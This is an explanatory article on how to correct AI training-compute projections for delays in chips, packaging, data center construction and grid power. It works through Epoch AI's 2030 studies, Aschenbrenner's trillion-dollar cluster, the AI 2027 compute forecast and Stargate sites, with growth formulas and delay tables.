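# Adjusting AI compute projections for hardware and construction delays

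## Training compute and the chain that supplies it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the largest known training runs have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute used in the largest runs has grown several-fold a year for over a decade. Because models trained with more compute have generally performed better, many forecasts of AI start by extending that growth some years ahead. But more operations need more chips, and the chips need factories to make them, buildings to house them and electricity to run them. Any of these can be delayed, so forecasters who extend the trend have to decide how much to lower their projections to account for delays.

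### Units

FLOP is a count of operations, while FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. A chip's FLOP count grows for as long as it runs.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, divides training into pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and a later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches it to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant. Training compute here means the compute used in both stages. Some published figures cover only pretraining, and comparing one of those with a figure for both stages can suggest a slowdown or jump that never happened.

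Compute stock is the AI computing capacity that a company, or the world, has at a given date, usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) defines one H100e as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI models, chips and data centers, and most of the figures below come from it. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, a June 2026 analysis by Epoch AI's Ben Cottier, chip makers had sold 20.2 million H100e by the end of 2025. No single training run uses anywhere near all of that. Developers divide their capacity between experiments, final training runs and inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute for all three purposes combined at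 the end of 2025.

An H100e figure also depends on the choice of numerical precision, since chips run faster on numbers with fewer bits. Cottier's analysis rates chips at 8 bits. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, uses 16 bits, to match the way OpenAI trained GPT-4. On older chips the 8-bit speed is about twice the 16-bit speed, but on Nvidia's Rubin generation it is about 4.4 times, according to the commenter Vladimir Nesov in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. One Rubin chip therefore counts for more than twice as many H100e at 8 bits as at 16, so an 8-bit H100e total overstates how much a site full of Rubin chips adds to a 16-bit training run.

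Builders mostly describe their sites by power. IT power is the capacity for the computing equipment alone, while facility power covers the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI puts facility power at about 1.3 times IT power, so a site with 1 gigawatt (GW) of facility power has about 770 megawatts (MW) of IT power. Announcements often give gigawatts without specifying IT or facility power. Mistaking one for the other gives an error of a factor of 1.3, or about two months of growth at recent rates.

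Gigawatts don't convert into H100e at a fixed rate, because newer chips do more work per watt. For example, Epoch AI puts the New Carlisle data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 700,000 H100e on 1.1 GW. If the 1.1 GW is facility power, each H100e there uses about 1.2 kilowatts of IT power.

### What makes up a training run

Four quantities multiplied together give the training compute of a run:

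training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × length of the run

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data, one another and repairs.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second at 40% utilization. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so a 90-day training run comes to roughly 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That length is realistic, since *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong thread, gives three to four months as the usual outside estimate for the largest runs.

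Grok 3, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in February 2025, is a real case close to this one. The table *Compute-intensive models* lists its training compute as 4.64 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an estimate based partly on training time for a cluster of 100,000 H100s. With the round numbers above, that many chips would reach the total in 134 days at 40% utilization, or in 90 days at 60%. Outsiders often know roughly how many chips a developer has but seldom know the utilization or training time.

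Estimates of training compute for single models have wide margins of error. Epoch AI labels its own as "Confident" (within a factor of 3), "Likely" (within a factor of 10) or "Speculative" (within a factor of 30). If training compute grows fivefold a year, it triples in about eight months, so even a "Confident" estimate for one model is too imprecise to show a six-month delay. A trend fitted to many models might show the delay if it lasts.

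Epoch AI fitted a trend to each of the four quantities among the largest models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Utilization grew perhaps 1.1-fold, but only 22 models had usable data and Epoch AI left it out. The first three rates multiply to about 3.6, a little under the 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack a figure for at least one quantity.

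More chips account for about 40% of the growth and longer runs for about a third. Longer runs will contribute less over time because, as Epoch AI reasons, better chips and algorithms keep arriving during a long run. The rest of the growth has to come from more or faster chips, which the supply chain must deliver.

### The supply chain, link by link

The chain begins at a fab, a factory that prints circuits onto silicon wafers. Most AI chips are made in fabs owned by TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures other firms' designs. TSMC announces when a new plant or manufacturing process will reach volume production. The plant or process is "late" if volume production starts after that date, or starts on time but yields too few working chips per wafer.

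The next step is packaging, which joins the logic chip to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast enough to keep the chip supplied with data. TSMC's CoWoS is the main packaging method, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Delays at this stage usually occur because a packaging line misses its output target, for example by reaching only half of a planned doubling, or because a new memory stack fails the chip designer's tests and holds up an accelerator that is otherwise ready. They rarely involve a facility opening late. Manufacturers give capacity targets, often in calls with investors, but the public may first learn of a shortfall when a customer complains.

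The finished part is an accelerator, a chip built for AI work. The chip's designer announces its launch. Nvidia does this for its own chips, and Google does it for the TPUs it develops with Broadcom. A launch date is a poor milestone because the first units can ship on time while volume shipments follow some quarters later. Total computing power depends on the generation of the chips as well as their number. In Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom's TPU shipments rise about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, but their combined computing power doubles to 2 million H100e because the newer chips are more powerful. If the newer TPUs had slipped by a quarter and Broadcom had shipped the same number of older ones instead, computing power would have risen by only about 65%.

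A delay at any of these early stages of the supply chain affects every buyer of the chip involved. Later in the chain, schedules and problems vary by site.

The data center shell is the building. The company that will own or rent it announces the opening, and permit filings often give further dates, which Epoch AI compares with satellite images. For the sites it tracked in 2025, Epoch AI put the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power at 1 to 3.6 years. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis. Epoch AI's current summary figure, from *Trends in AI* (2026), is 2.1 years for a gigawatt-scale site. Lead time, the time from the decision to build or buy capacity to its use, is longer than construction time because land, permits and equipment orders come first.

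A data center is "late" here if its building is finished but cannot run its full load of chips, which can happen when power or cooling is delayed. The utility sets the date of a grid connection, but the date depends on the turbine maker if the developer plans its own gas turbines. Epoch AI infers a site's capacity largely from the chillers and cooling towers visible from above. This is a good guide to how many chips the site could run, but a less reliable measure of current use.

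Installation involves placing racks of accelerators, wiring them together and testing them, after which the operator declares the site operational. Cottier's analysis allows three months between the sale of a chip and its use. Large sites open in stages, and companies do not always make the stages clear. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would open its first phase in March 2026 and become fully operational in September 2027. Such a site could meet the first date and miss the second by a year, so it could fairly be described as either on time or a year late. A slip is the time between the date promised for a milestone and the date it is reached, so a reported slip is hard to interpret unless the milestone is named.

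The last link is the training run. Only the developer knows when it starts, and outsiders see the model's launch. R&D World noted that Grok 5 missed a launch planned for the end of 2025. A late model is weak evidence of late hardware, though, because runs can fail and developers can change their minds. For example, Nesov's comment in the backslashN thread mentions an Anthropic pretraining run that was voluntarily postponed to January 2027.

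Delays in this chain add up when steps happen in sequence and overlap when they happen in parallel. A late wafer delays packaging, which delays the finished accelerator. Chip production and site construction run in parallel until installation, so if the chips are three months late and the grid connection is six months late, the site opens six months late rather than nine.

### The growth trend

The training compute of frontier language models, meaning the largest of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. At the fivefold rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and the total increase since 2020 is roughly 10,000-fold. For AI models since 2010, Epoch AI's figure is 4.4x a year. Because growth compounds, a 6x trend is about five times higher than a 4x trend after four years. That gap equals a full year of growth at the central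 rate, even before accounting for construction delays.

In 2024, when Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing 4x to 5x a year, it recommended using that figure as a baseline for expectations before considering bottlenecks or speed-ups.

The supply of AI computing power has recently grown more slowly than training compute. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. These rates cover fewer years than the fivefold trend in training compute, so the comparison is rough. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold, the largest training runs must use a growing share of the available computing power, last longer, or use their chips more efficiently.

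The largest training run may not have kept growing at 5x a year. The largest known run on Epoch AI's summary page is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is barely above Grok 3, which Epoch AI identifies as the first model over 10²⁶. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 3 would have brought the largest run to about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, some 17 times the Grok 4 figure. The summary page may be out of date, since Colossus 2 has overtaken the data center it lists as the largest. Grok 3 may also have been unusually large for its date, and developers publish little about their biggest models.

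Recent disclosures suggest that frontier training runs have been smaller than many outsiders assumed. backslashN reports that, according to Anthropic, its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Nesov replies that this covers most of the Claude models released in 2026 but that the largest may have used more, and guesses that the postponed run would use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The fivefold trend is therefore well supported historically, but its most recent part is uncertain, and growth may already have slowed somewhat without outsiders being able to see it.

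Near-term growth in the largest training runs depends on a few known data centers. In November 2025 Epoch AI calculated that, if the trend held, the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e. Colossus 2, the largest known data center, has about 1.5 million. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028, according to Epoch AI. Unless developers spread a run over several sites, delays at one or two data centers could hold back the largest run.

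### Moving the curve or bending it

When training compute quadruples every year, it doubles every six months, so a developer running six months behind has half the projected training compute on any given date. A developer three months behind has about 30% less than projected. If training compute grew by 10% a year, a delay of a few months would hardly matter.

The long-term effect of delays depends on whether they postpone growth once or lower the growth rate. After a one-time delay, compute still grows by the same factor each year, so a developer six months behind the old projection in 2027 is still six months behind in 2030. A lower growth rate widens the gap every year. If growth drops from 4x to 3x a year, training compute is a quarter below the old projection after one year and more than two thirds below it after four.

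At first, a delay that shifts the compute curve later looks the same as one that slows its growth. Suppose a data center gets its grid connection six months late. If the next two sites are also six months late, the curve has shifted, but if they are 12 and 18 months late, respectively, growth is slowing.

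## Finding the delays a projection already includes

A projection may already include some of the delay a forecaster wants to adjust for. Suppose new training clusters have opened six months behind schedule for years, and someone fits a growth curve to the models trained on them. The curve uses the models' actual release dates, which were six months later than planned, so extending it assumes that future clusters will also be six months late. Pushing the projection back another six months would count the same delay twice and, at fourfold growth a year, halve the projected compute for any given date.

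The right correction is the expected future delay minus the delay already in the projection. If the projection already includes six months of delay and the forecaster expects nine, the correction is three months. If compute grows fourfold a year, deducting all nine months would lower the projection by about 65% instead of 30%.

### Three kinds of projection

A trend fitted to past growth already includes the delays that were normal in the years it covers. Epoch AI's figure of 4x to 5x growth a year is based on release dates, so it includes any delay between ordering the chips and releasing the model. As a check, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 after training it with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Growth of 4x a year from there gives 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 5x gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵, so the trend came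 close without any deduction for delay. This was an easy test, since the growth rate came partly from the same models. Data from before GPT-3 alone gave rates between 3.2x and 6.9x, which would have put GPT-4 anywhere from about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A trend can also include growth that is about to end. The length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. On current trends, runs will reach that limit around 2027. If they then stopped getting longer and developers didn't add chips to compensate, growth in training compute of 5x a year would drop to about 3.6x. Construction delays wouldn't cause this slowdown, so it needs a separate correction.

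A bottom-up feasibility study estimates how many chips and how much power the industry could supply by some date, then works out the largest training run that supply would allow. These estimates depend on assumed build rates. The projection already includes ordinary delays if those rates come from experience, but not if they come from a manufacturer's targets.

The third kind of projection adds up what companies have announced. It usually contains no allowance for delay, because every date in it is a target. Sites that open early don't make up for the capacity missing from late ones, because opening early adds nothing to the total on the target date.

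Most well-known forecasts mix these methods, so each has to be taken apart separately.

### Epoch AI's studies of 2030

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four possible limits would allow.

| Constraint | Estimated supply or limit by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
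|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, sites across the US | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100e for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Minimum time for each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Developers divide training data into tokens, which are small pieces such as parts of words. Latency matters because larger models need more steps in sequence, and adding chips can't make a step instantaneous.

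Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4, would likely be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit reached, followed by chips. Extrapolating the 4x trend gives the same number. The number is best understood as a trend extrapolation that Epoch AI found to be feasible given supply limits, and it already includes the delays that occurred during the trend. Epoch AI mostly set aside the question of whether developers would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

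The power estimate is an example of how the supply check includes delay. Epoch AI started from about 40 GW of US data center capacity in 2024. It considered growth of 10% to 30% a year and took 15% as its central rate, which gives about 90 GW by 2030. Uses other than AI would need about 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of the AI capacity and use 80% of its share for one training run, which would give that run about 8 GW. Because the inputs are uncertain, the table gives a range of 2 to 45 GW.

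The central growth rate of 15% a year came from forecasts by utilities and analysts of how much data centers would actually grow, which ought to allow for ordinary construction delays. Builders' plans for 2024 and 2025 implied much faster growth of 32% a year "if completed on time", after about 20% a year from 2019 to 2023. Anyone who lowers the central rate because data centers run late is probably counting those delays twice. The error would greatly affect the estimate for AI, which gets only the capacity that other uses leave over. With 12% growth instead of 15%, total capacity would reach about 79 GW, and AI's part would fall from about 30 GW to 19 GW.

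Epoch AI also listed long lead times: about ten years for a transmission line, an average of five years in the queue to connect a new power plant, and up to two years for a transformer. It assumed that power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts already expected, and didn't convert the lead times into delays at particular sites. It noted that a company planning three to five years ahead might get more power.

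The projection assumed that chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year, in line with packaging and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC's packaging capacity had recently grown at such rates, but the figure of 60% a year through 2026 was an announced plan, and the projection makes no separate deduction for a packaging line that misses its target. But the resulting chip estimate spans a factor of 20, equal to more than two years of growth at 4x a year, so a six-month slip at one supplier fits easily within it. A forecaster could reasonably lower the central estimate for such a slip, but lowering the low end too would assume that it didn't already include any delays.

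A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, relied more openly on the trend. Extending growth of 4x to 5x a year gave about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, for a training run drawing roughly 10 GW. The 2024 compute figure was twice as large, but both come from extending the trend, and a factor of two is only five or six months of growth at these rates. The lower figure therefore doesn't reflect a deduction for delay. Epoch AI discussed what might slow growth, including nervous investors, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy, and said that runs beyond a few gigawatts might be logistically impossible by 2030, but it didn't reduce its central figure to account for any of this.

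The projection also depends on single runs using a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI expected installed AI capacity to grow only 2.3x a year, but thought the largest runs could grow faster because they used about 2.5% of it. At those rates, their share nearly doubles each year and passes a third after four years, unless runs also get longer. Chip delays would make that share rise faster.

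Epoch AI also worked with EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, on an estimate of the power that the largest training runs will draw. They arrived at 4 to 16 GW in 2030. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) gives the inputs. Training compute has grown 4.2x a year since 2018, hardware should become 33% to 52% more energy-efficient each year, and runs should get 10% to 20% longer, which spreads the same work over more time. The lowest values for efficiency and length give the fastest growth in power:

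4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10) ≈ 2.9 times a year

The slow end of the forecast, 2.2x a year, continues the historical growth in power. Both ends are estimates of demand. Epoch AI warned that it hadn't modeled the bottlenecks in detail and that that much power might not be available by 2030, especially at the top of the range. The 16 GW is what a run would need if compute stayed on course, whether or not utilities could deliver it on time. A forecaster who expects the grid to fall further behind than it has in the past can lower the projection to account for that without counting the same delay twice.

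### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a much larger projection in 2024, in "IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", part of *Situational Awareness*. He started with the cluster that trained GPT-4 and assumed that training compute would grow by half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2x, each year.

| Year | Largest cluster (H100e) | Cost | Power |
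|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

The last row is the trillion-dollar cluster, a single AI computing installation costing about $1 trillion. Aschenbrenner described the numbers as rough. The cost figure is based on getting about 35% more computing per dollar each year, and the power figure is based on a constant 1 kilowatt per H100e.

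The 100 GW in the last row would be over 20% of US electricity production, while Epoch AI's 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run needed about 6 GW. Yet the two runs are similar in size, since 100 million H100e at 40% utilization for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their power needs differ mostly because Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24. A power shortage that rules out Situational Awareness's 2030 cluster might therefore not prevent Epoch AI's run.

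Aschenbrenner considered delays in Situational Awareness. He called power the binding constraint, and wrote that a buyer might wait a year for chips but much longer for power, land, permits and construction. He complained that permitting and environmental review turn projects of a few years into decade-long ones. He proposed using natural gas, and estimated that 40 rigs could drill the roughly 1,200 wells needed for a 100 GW cluster in less than a year, and that efficient gas plants take about two years to build. He also thought TSMC would have to build dozens of large new fabs to meet total demand for AI chips.

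None of this changed the dates in the table, which follow the trend line through 2030. They include delays from a period when the largest clusters drew tens of megawatts, less than many ordinary data centers, but not the delays of powering a 10 GW site for the first time. A forecaster with good evidence on those delays can subtract for them in the 2028 and 2030 rows with little risk of double counting.

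### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied its numbers for computing power, using a supply model with more parts than Aschenbrenner's. It projects that the world's compute stock will grow 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The leading company's share of that stock grows 1.5x a year, so its compute grows 3.4x a year, or about 40-fold in three years.

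The 2.25x comes from chips improving 1.35x a year and production growing 1.65x a year. Dean expected no shortage of wafers before 2028, since AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's output on its two most relevant processes in 2023. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory limit production. TSMC planned to expand packaging 1.6x a year, and SK Hynix projected similar growth in demand for its memory. Dean expected both companies to reach 2x, then divided that by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make and more units fail.

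The forecast already includes a deduction for manufacturing trouble, so someone who cuts the 1.65x because of poor packaging yields is likely to count that trouble twice. But Dean had first raised the rate above the manufacturers' own expectations, and the deduction brings it back to almost exactly what they had projected. Evidence that packaging plants usually miss their announced targets would therefore be a good reason to lower the 1.65x.

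Dean's forecast includes no delay for installing chips. All 60 million H100e produced in 2027 count toward the stock at the end of that year, which rises from 40 million to 100 million, so a chip made in December counts as available in December. At 2.25x annual growth, allowing three months between a chip's sale and its use lowers the usable stock by about 18%.

Power doesn't limit compute growth in the model. Dean multiplied the compute stock by the power needed per H100e, which falls to 550 watts by 2027, to get about 60 GW for AI worldwide and 10 GW for the leading company. Dean compared these totals with US generating capacity but didn't model when sites would be connected to the grid, so any allowance for late connections has to be added separately.

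A correction's effect depends on which of the two rates it changes. Late memory or packaging means fewer chips for everyone, so it lowers the 2.25x rate. A late data center at the leading company mostly lowers the 1.5x growth in that company's share, since the chips can go to a rival with space for them. If the share didn't grow, the company's stock of compute would rise about 11-fold in three years instead of 40-fold.

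The 3.4x also describes compute stock, and training compute grows at a different rate. Dean projected that the leading company would use about 40% of its compute for training runs through 2026 but only 20% by the end of 2027, because research experiments would take a growing share. A one-time three-month delay in the stock needn't delay the main training run by three months if the company can postpone experiments instead.

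### Stargate and other company roadmaps

Stargate is a $500 billion data center program run by OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projected that the program's seven US sites would have over 9 GW of facility power by 2029, enough for about 20 million H100e. The projected dates below are as of April 2026.

| Site | Planned facility power (GW) | Construction began | Projected completion |
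|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Q2 2024 | Q3 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Q1 2026 | Q4 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Q4 2025 | Unknown |

Five sites with different sizes and starting dates are all due to finish in the same quarter. That looks more like a deadline for the whole program than five separate forecasts. The program reaches its full total by 2029 only if all five sites meet that deadline. If each had an independent 70% chance of doing so, the chance of all five meeting it would be about 17%. The chances aren't independent, because a shortage of equipment or money could delay several sites at once, but the full total is still close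 to a best case.

Even so, the table may already include some delay. OpenAI had announced that Milam County and Lordstown could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027. Epoch AI has Milam County finishing at the end of 2028 and gives no date for Lordstown. If OpenAI's 2027 date was a promise, Epoch AI's date for Milam County already includes a year of delay. A forecaster who finds that data centers typically open a year later than their owners promise, and so adds a year to the 2028 date, would count that delay twice.

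The dates don't all refer to the same milestone either. Vantage, the developer in Shackelford County, gave late 2026 as the delivery date for the first building. Epoch AI points out that this is when the tenant receives the building, not when the data center is fully running. Vantage also lists the site's IT power as 1.4 GW, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW of facility power because of the Texas heat and the type of cooling. Someone who added Vantage's 1.4 GW to facility figures for the other sites would get a total about 0.6 GW too low and might mistake the gap for a delay.

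The $500 billion is even less useful as a measure of capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database estimates that a gigawatt of facility power costs about $30 billion, including chips, so the seven sites should cost roughly $280 billion. Either the $500 billion covers more than these sites, or they will cost much more than estimated.

Roadmaps also change and overlap. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but redirected the extra capacity to other locations, and Microsoft took on an adjacent 900 MW site. OpenAI's roadmap for Abilene therefore shrank by 0.9 GW, though the world's planned capacity may have grown. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for all its data centers is "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. That total presumably includes the Stargate sites, so adding them to it would count them twice. Most of the Stargate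 sites finish only at the end of 2028, so much of the 2027 capacity would have to come from their early phases or from other sites.

### A checklist before adjusting

1. **What does the projection measure?** It may be training compute, compute stock, power or spending, for one company or for the world. Coverage matters as well. Epoch AI estimates that its data center database included 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Its total can therefore rise because Epoch AI found more sites, even if nobody built faster.

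2. **Which date counts as "online"?** A developer may mean the handover of a building, the first phase or full operation. A trend in training compute usually goes by the model's release, which comes later than any of these. Slips measured at one milestone don't transfer directly to another.

3. **Are the dates promises or medians?** SynMax's *The WPI Online Date Is Live* describes a commercial forecast that gives an earliest, a median and a latest date for each project, based on past build times. If the medians are accurate, a project is as likely to beat its date as to miss it, and no further deduction is due. Dates in permits and filings are closer to promises. Epoch AI's records note, for instance, that one Abilene building was not fully operational when a regulatory filing said it was due.

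4. **Which delays are already in?** A fitted trend has the usual delays of its period, and a supply model has those behind its build rates. Selection can remove some risk as well. Epoch AI lists a planned data center only if construction has started and the site has a significant chance of completion. A cancellation rate that includes projects abandoned before anyone broke ground would be too high for the sites on that list.

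## Calculating the effect of a late start and of slower growth

A forecaster who has worked out how many months of delay a projection leaves out still has to turn those months into compute. The starting point is the formula for steady growth:

C(t) = C₀ × g^t

Here C₀ is compute today, g is the yearly growth factor and t is the number of years from now. At g = 4, compute is 16 times today's level after two years and 64 times after three. The formula works for training compute, compute stock and the size of the largest data center, but each has its own g.

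### A one-time delay

If everything happens d years late, compute at time t is whatever the old projection gave for d years earlier:

C₀ × g^(t − d) = C(t) × g^(−d)

The delay multiplies compute on every date by g^(−d). This factor doesn't depend on t, so the percentage shortfall is the same in 2027 as in 2035.

| Yearly growth | 3 months late | 6 months late | 12 months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 20% less compute | 37% less | 60% less |
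| 3x | 24% less | 42% less | 67% less |
| 4x | 29% less | 50% less | 75% less |
| 5x | 33% less | 55% less | 80% less |

If compute grows 4x per year, a developer running 12 months late has 75% less compute than projected on any given date but reaches each milestone only 12 months late. A forecaster can correct for the delay by adding a year to the projected date of the first 10²⁸ FLOP training run, or by dividing the projected size of the largest run in 2029 by four. Applying both corrections to the same projection counts the delay twice.

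The formula also works backwards, which helps when a company reports a shortfall rather than a delay:

d = ln(projected compute ÷ actual compute) ÷ ln g

A company with 30% less compute than planned is about three months behind if its compute grows 4x a year, but nearly five months behind at 2.5x.

### Slower growth

If the annual growth factor drops from g to g′, compute after t years is (g′/g)^t times the old projection. For example, if growth slows from 4x to 3x a year, compute after five years is about 24% of the old projection.

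Milestones move too, and distant ones move furthest. A thousandfold rise takes ln 1000 ÷ ln g years:

| Yearly growth | Years for a thousandfold rise | Later than at 4x |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 5.0 | |
| 3x | 6.3 | 1.3 years |
| 2.5x | 7.5 | 2.6 years |
| 2x | 10.0 | 5.0 years |

To compare slower growth with a one-time delay, a forecaster can ask which delay would leave the same shortfall after t years:

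d = t × (1 − ln g′ ÷ ln g)

If annual growth drops from 4x to 3x, compute falls about 2.5 months further behind the original projection each year. After five years, the shortfall equals that from a one-time delay of about 12.5 months. The two corrections give the same result only at that point. A year later, compute is still at 24% of the original projection with the one-time delay, but at 18% with slower growth.

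Even at year five, a late start and slower growth delay milestones by different amounts. After a one-time delay of 12.5 months, the compute projected for year five arrives 12.5 months late. If compute instead grows 3x a year, it arrives almost 16 months late, because the developer has to make up the shortfall at the slower rate.

Slower growth often starts partway through a projection, and t then counts from that point. For example, Epoch AI notes that top developers' compute has grown faster than the world's, and that their growth will depend more on total chip production once they hold a much larger share of the world's compute. If training runs stop getting longer in 2027, growth drops from 5x to about 3.6x a year. This leaves a shortfall of 64% by 2030, the same as a one-time delay of seven or eight months.

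A projection may need both corrections. If compute stands still for d years and then grows at g′, it reaches C₀ × g′^(t − d) after t years. With a six-month standstill followed by 3x annual growth, a developer has about 18% of the compute projected for year four at 4x annual growth.

### Slips that repeat in every generation

Suppose a developer plans a new cluster every year, each four times as large as the one before. A constant slip leaves growth at 4x, because the clusters still open a year apart. If the slip lengthens by s years each time, the planned gap is P years and each cluster is G times larger, then:

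yearly growth = G^(1 ÷ (P + s))

If successive clusters slip by 6, 9 and 12 months, they open 15 months apart instead of 12, and annual growth drops from 4x to 3.0x. If the slips instead shrink from 12 months to 9 and then 6, the clusters open nine months apart and growth rises to 6.3x, but that rate can't last long after the slips reach zero.

The calculations above assume that the developer starts each cluster on schedule even if the previous one is late. If the developer instead waits for each cluster to work before starting the next, every delay also pushes back all later clusters. A six-month delay on each cluster then puts them 18 months apart, and growth falls to 2.5x a year.

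In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI argues that investors facing uncertain returns will pay for one step and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next. OpenAI hasn't waited so far, since work on the other six US Stargate sites began before Abilene was complete. But investors may become more cautious when a single step costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Delays that grow with scale

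Larger projects may also take longer. Let k be the number of years of delay added by each tenfold increase in compute.

At a growth factor of g, a tenfold increase takes 1 ÷ log₁₀ g years, which is 1.66 years at 4x. Each tenfold increase now takes k years more. The new growth rate follows directly:

log₁₀ g′ = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ log₁₀ g + k)

With g = 4 and k = 1, a tenfold increase takes 2.66 years instead of 1.66, and growth falls to about 2.4x a year. A delay that grows by a fixed amount per tenfold increase is equivalent to slower growth, so a forecaster who corrects for k shouldn't also lower g for the same reason.

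| Old growth | k = 4 months | k = 8 months | k = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2x | 2.0x | 1.9x | 1.8x |
| 4x | 3.2x | 2.7x | 2.4x |
| 5x | 3.7x | 3.0x | 2.6x |

Delays slow fast growth the most because it includes more tenfold increases each year. At k = 1, growth cannot exceed 10x a year, however much developers spend.

The values of k in the table come from Epoch AI's essay, but whether k is above zero is an empirical question. The essay's best guess is that lead times lengthen by around a year per tenfold increase. It later uses eight months as the main estimate and four months as a plausible lower one.

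The essay's main example implies a k much larger than 1. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2x a year, which would bring it to $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so k = 1 would delay it by only 1.8 years, to about 2032.

Epoch AI says that the delays accumulate, which might mean that each step waits for the one before. The first tenfold increase would then add one year and the second two more, for a total delay of about two and a half years by $1 trillion. That is half of the five-year delay, which would require k to be about 2.7. Growth would be 1.8x a year with k = 1 and 1.5x a year with the 2035 date, so anyone using the essay's figures has to choose between them.

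Epoch AI applies the argument mainly to compute stock. It thinks developers could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another one or two years by using a larger share of their stock for training. If the stock grows 1.8x a year, that share has to rise 2.8-fold a year. A developer whose largest run uses 10% of its stock would need 28% after one year and 77% after two, unless runs got longer. Training compute would therefore stay on its old trend for a while after the stock slowed, then slow abruptly.

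### A plateau followed by catch-up

Compute sometimes stops growing for a while and then catches up to its old trend line. In that case, the projection needs a large correction for dates during the plateau and none for dates after the catch-up.

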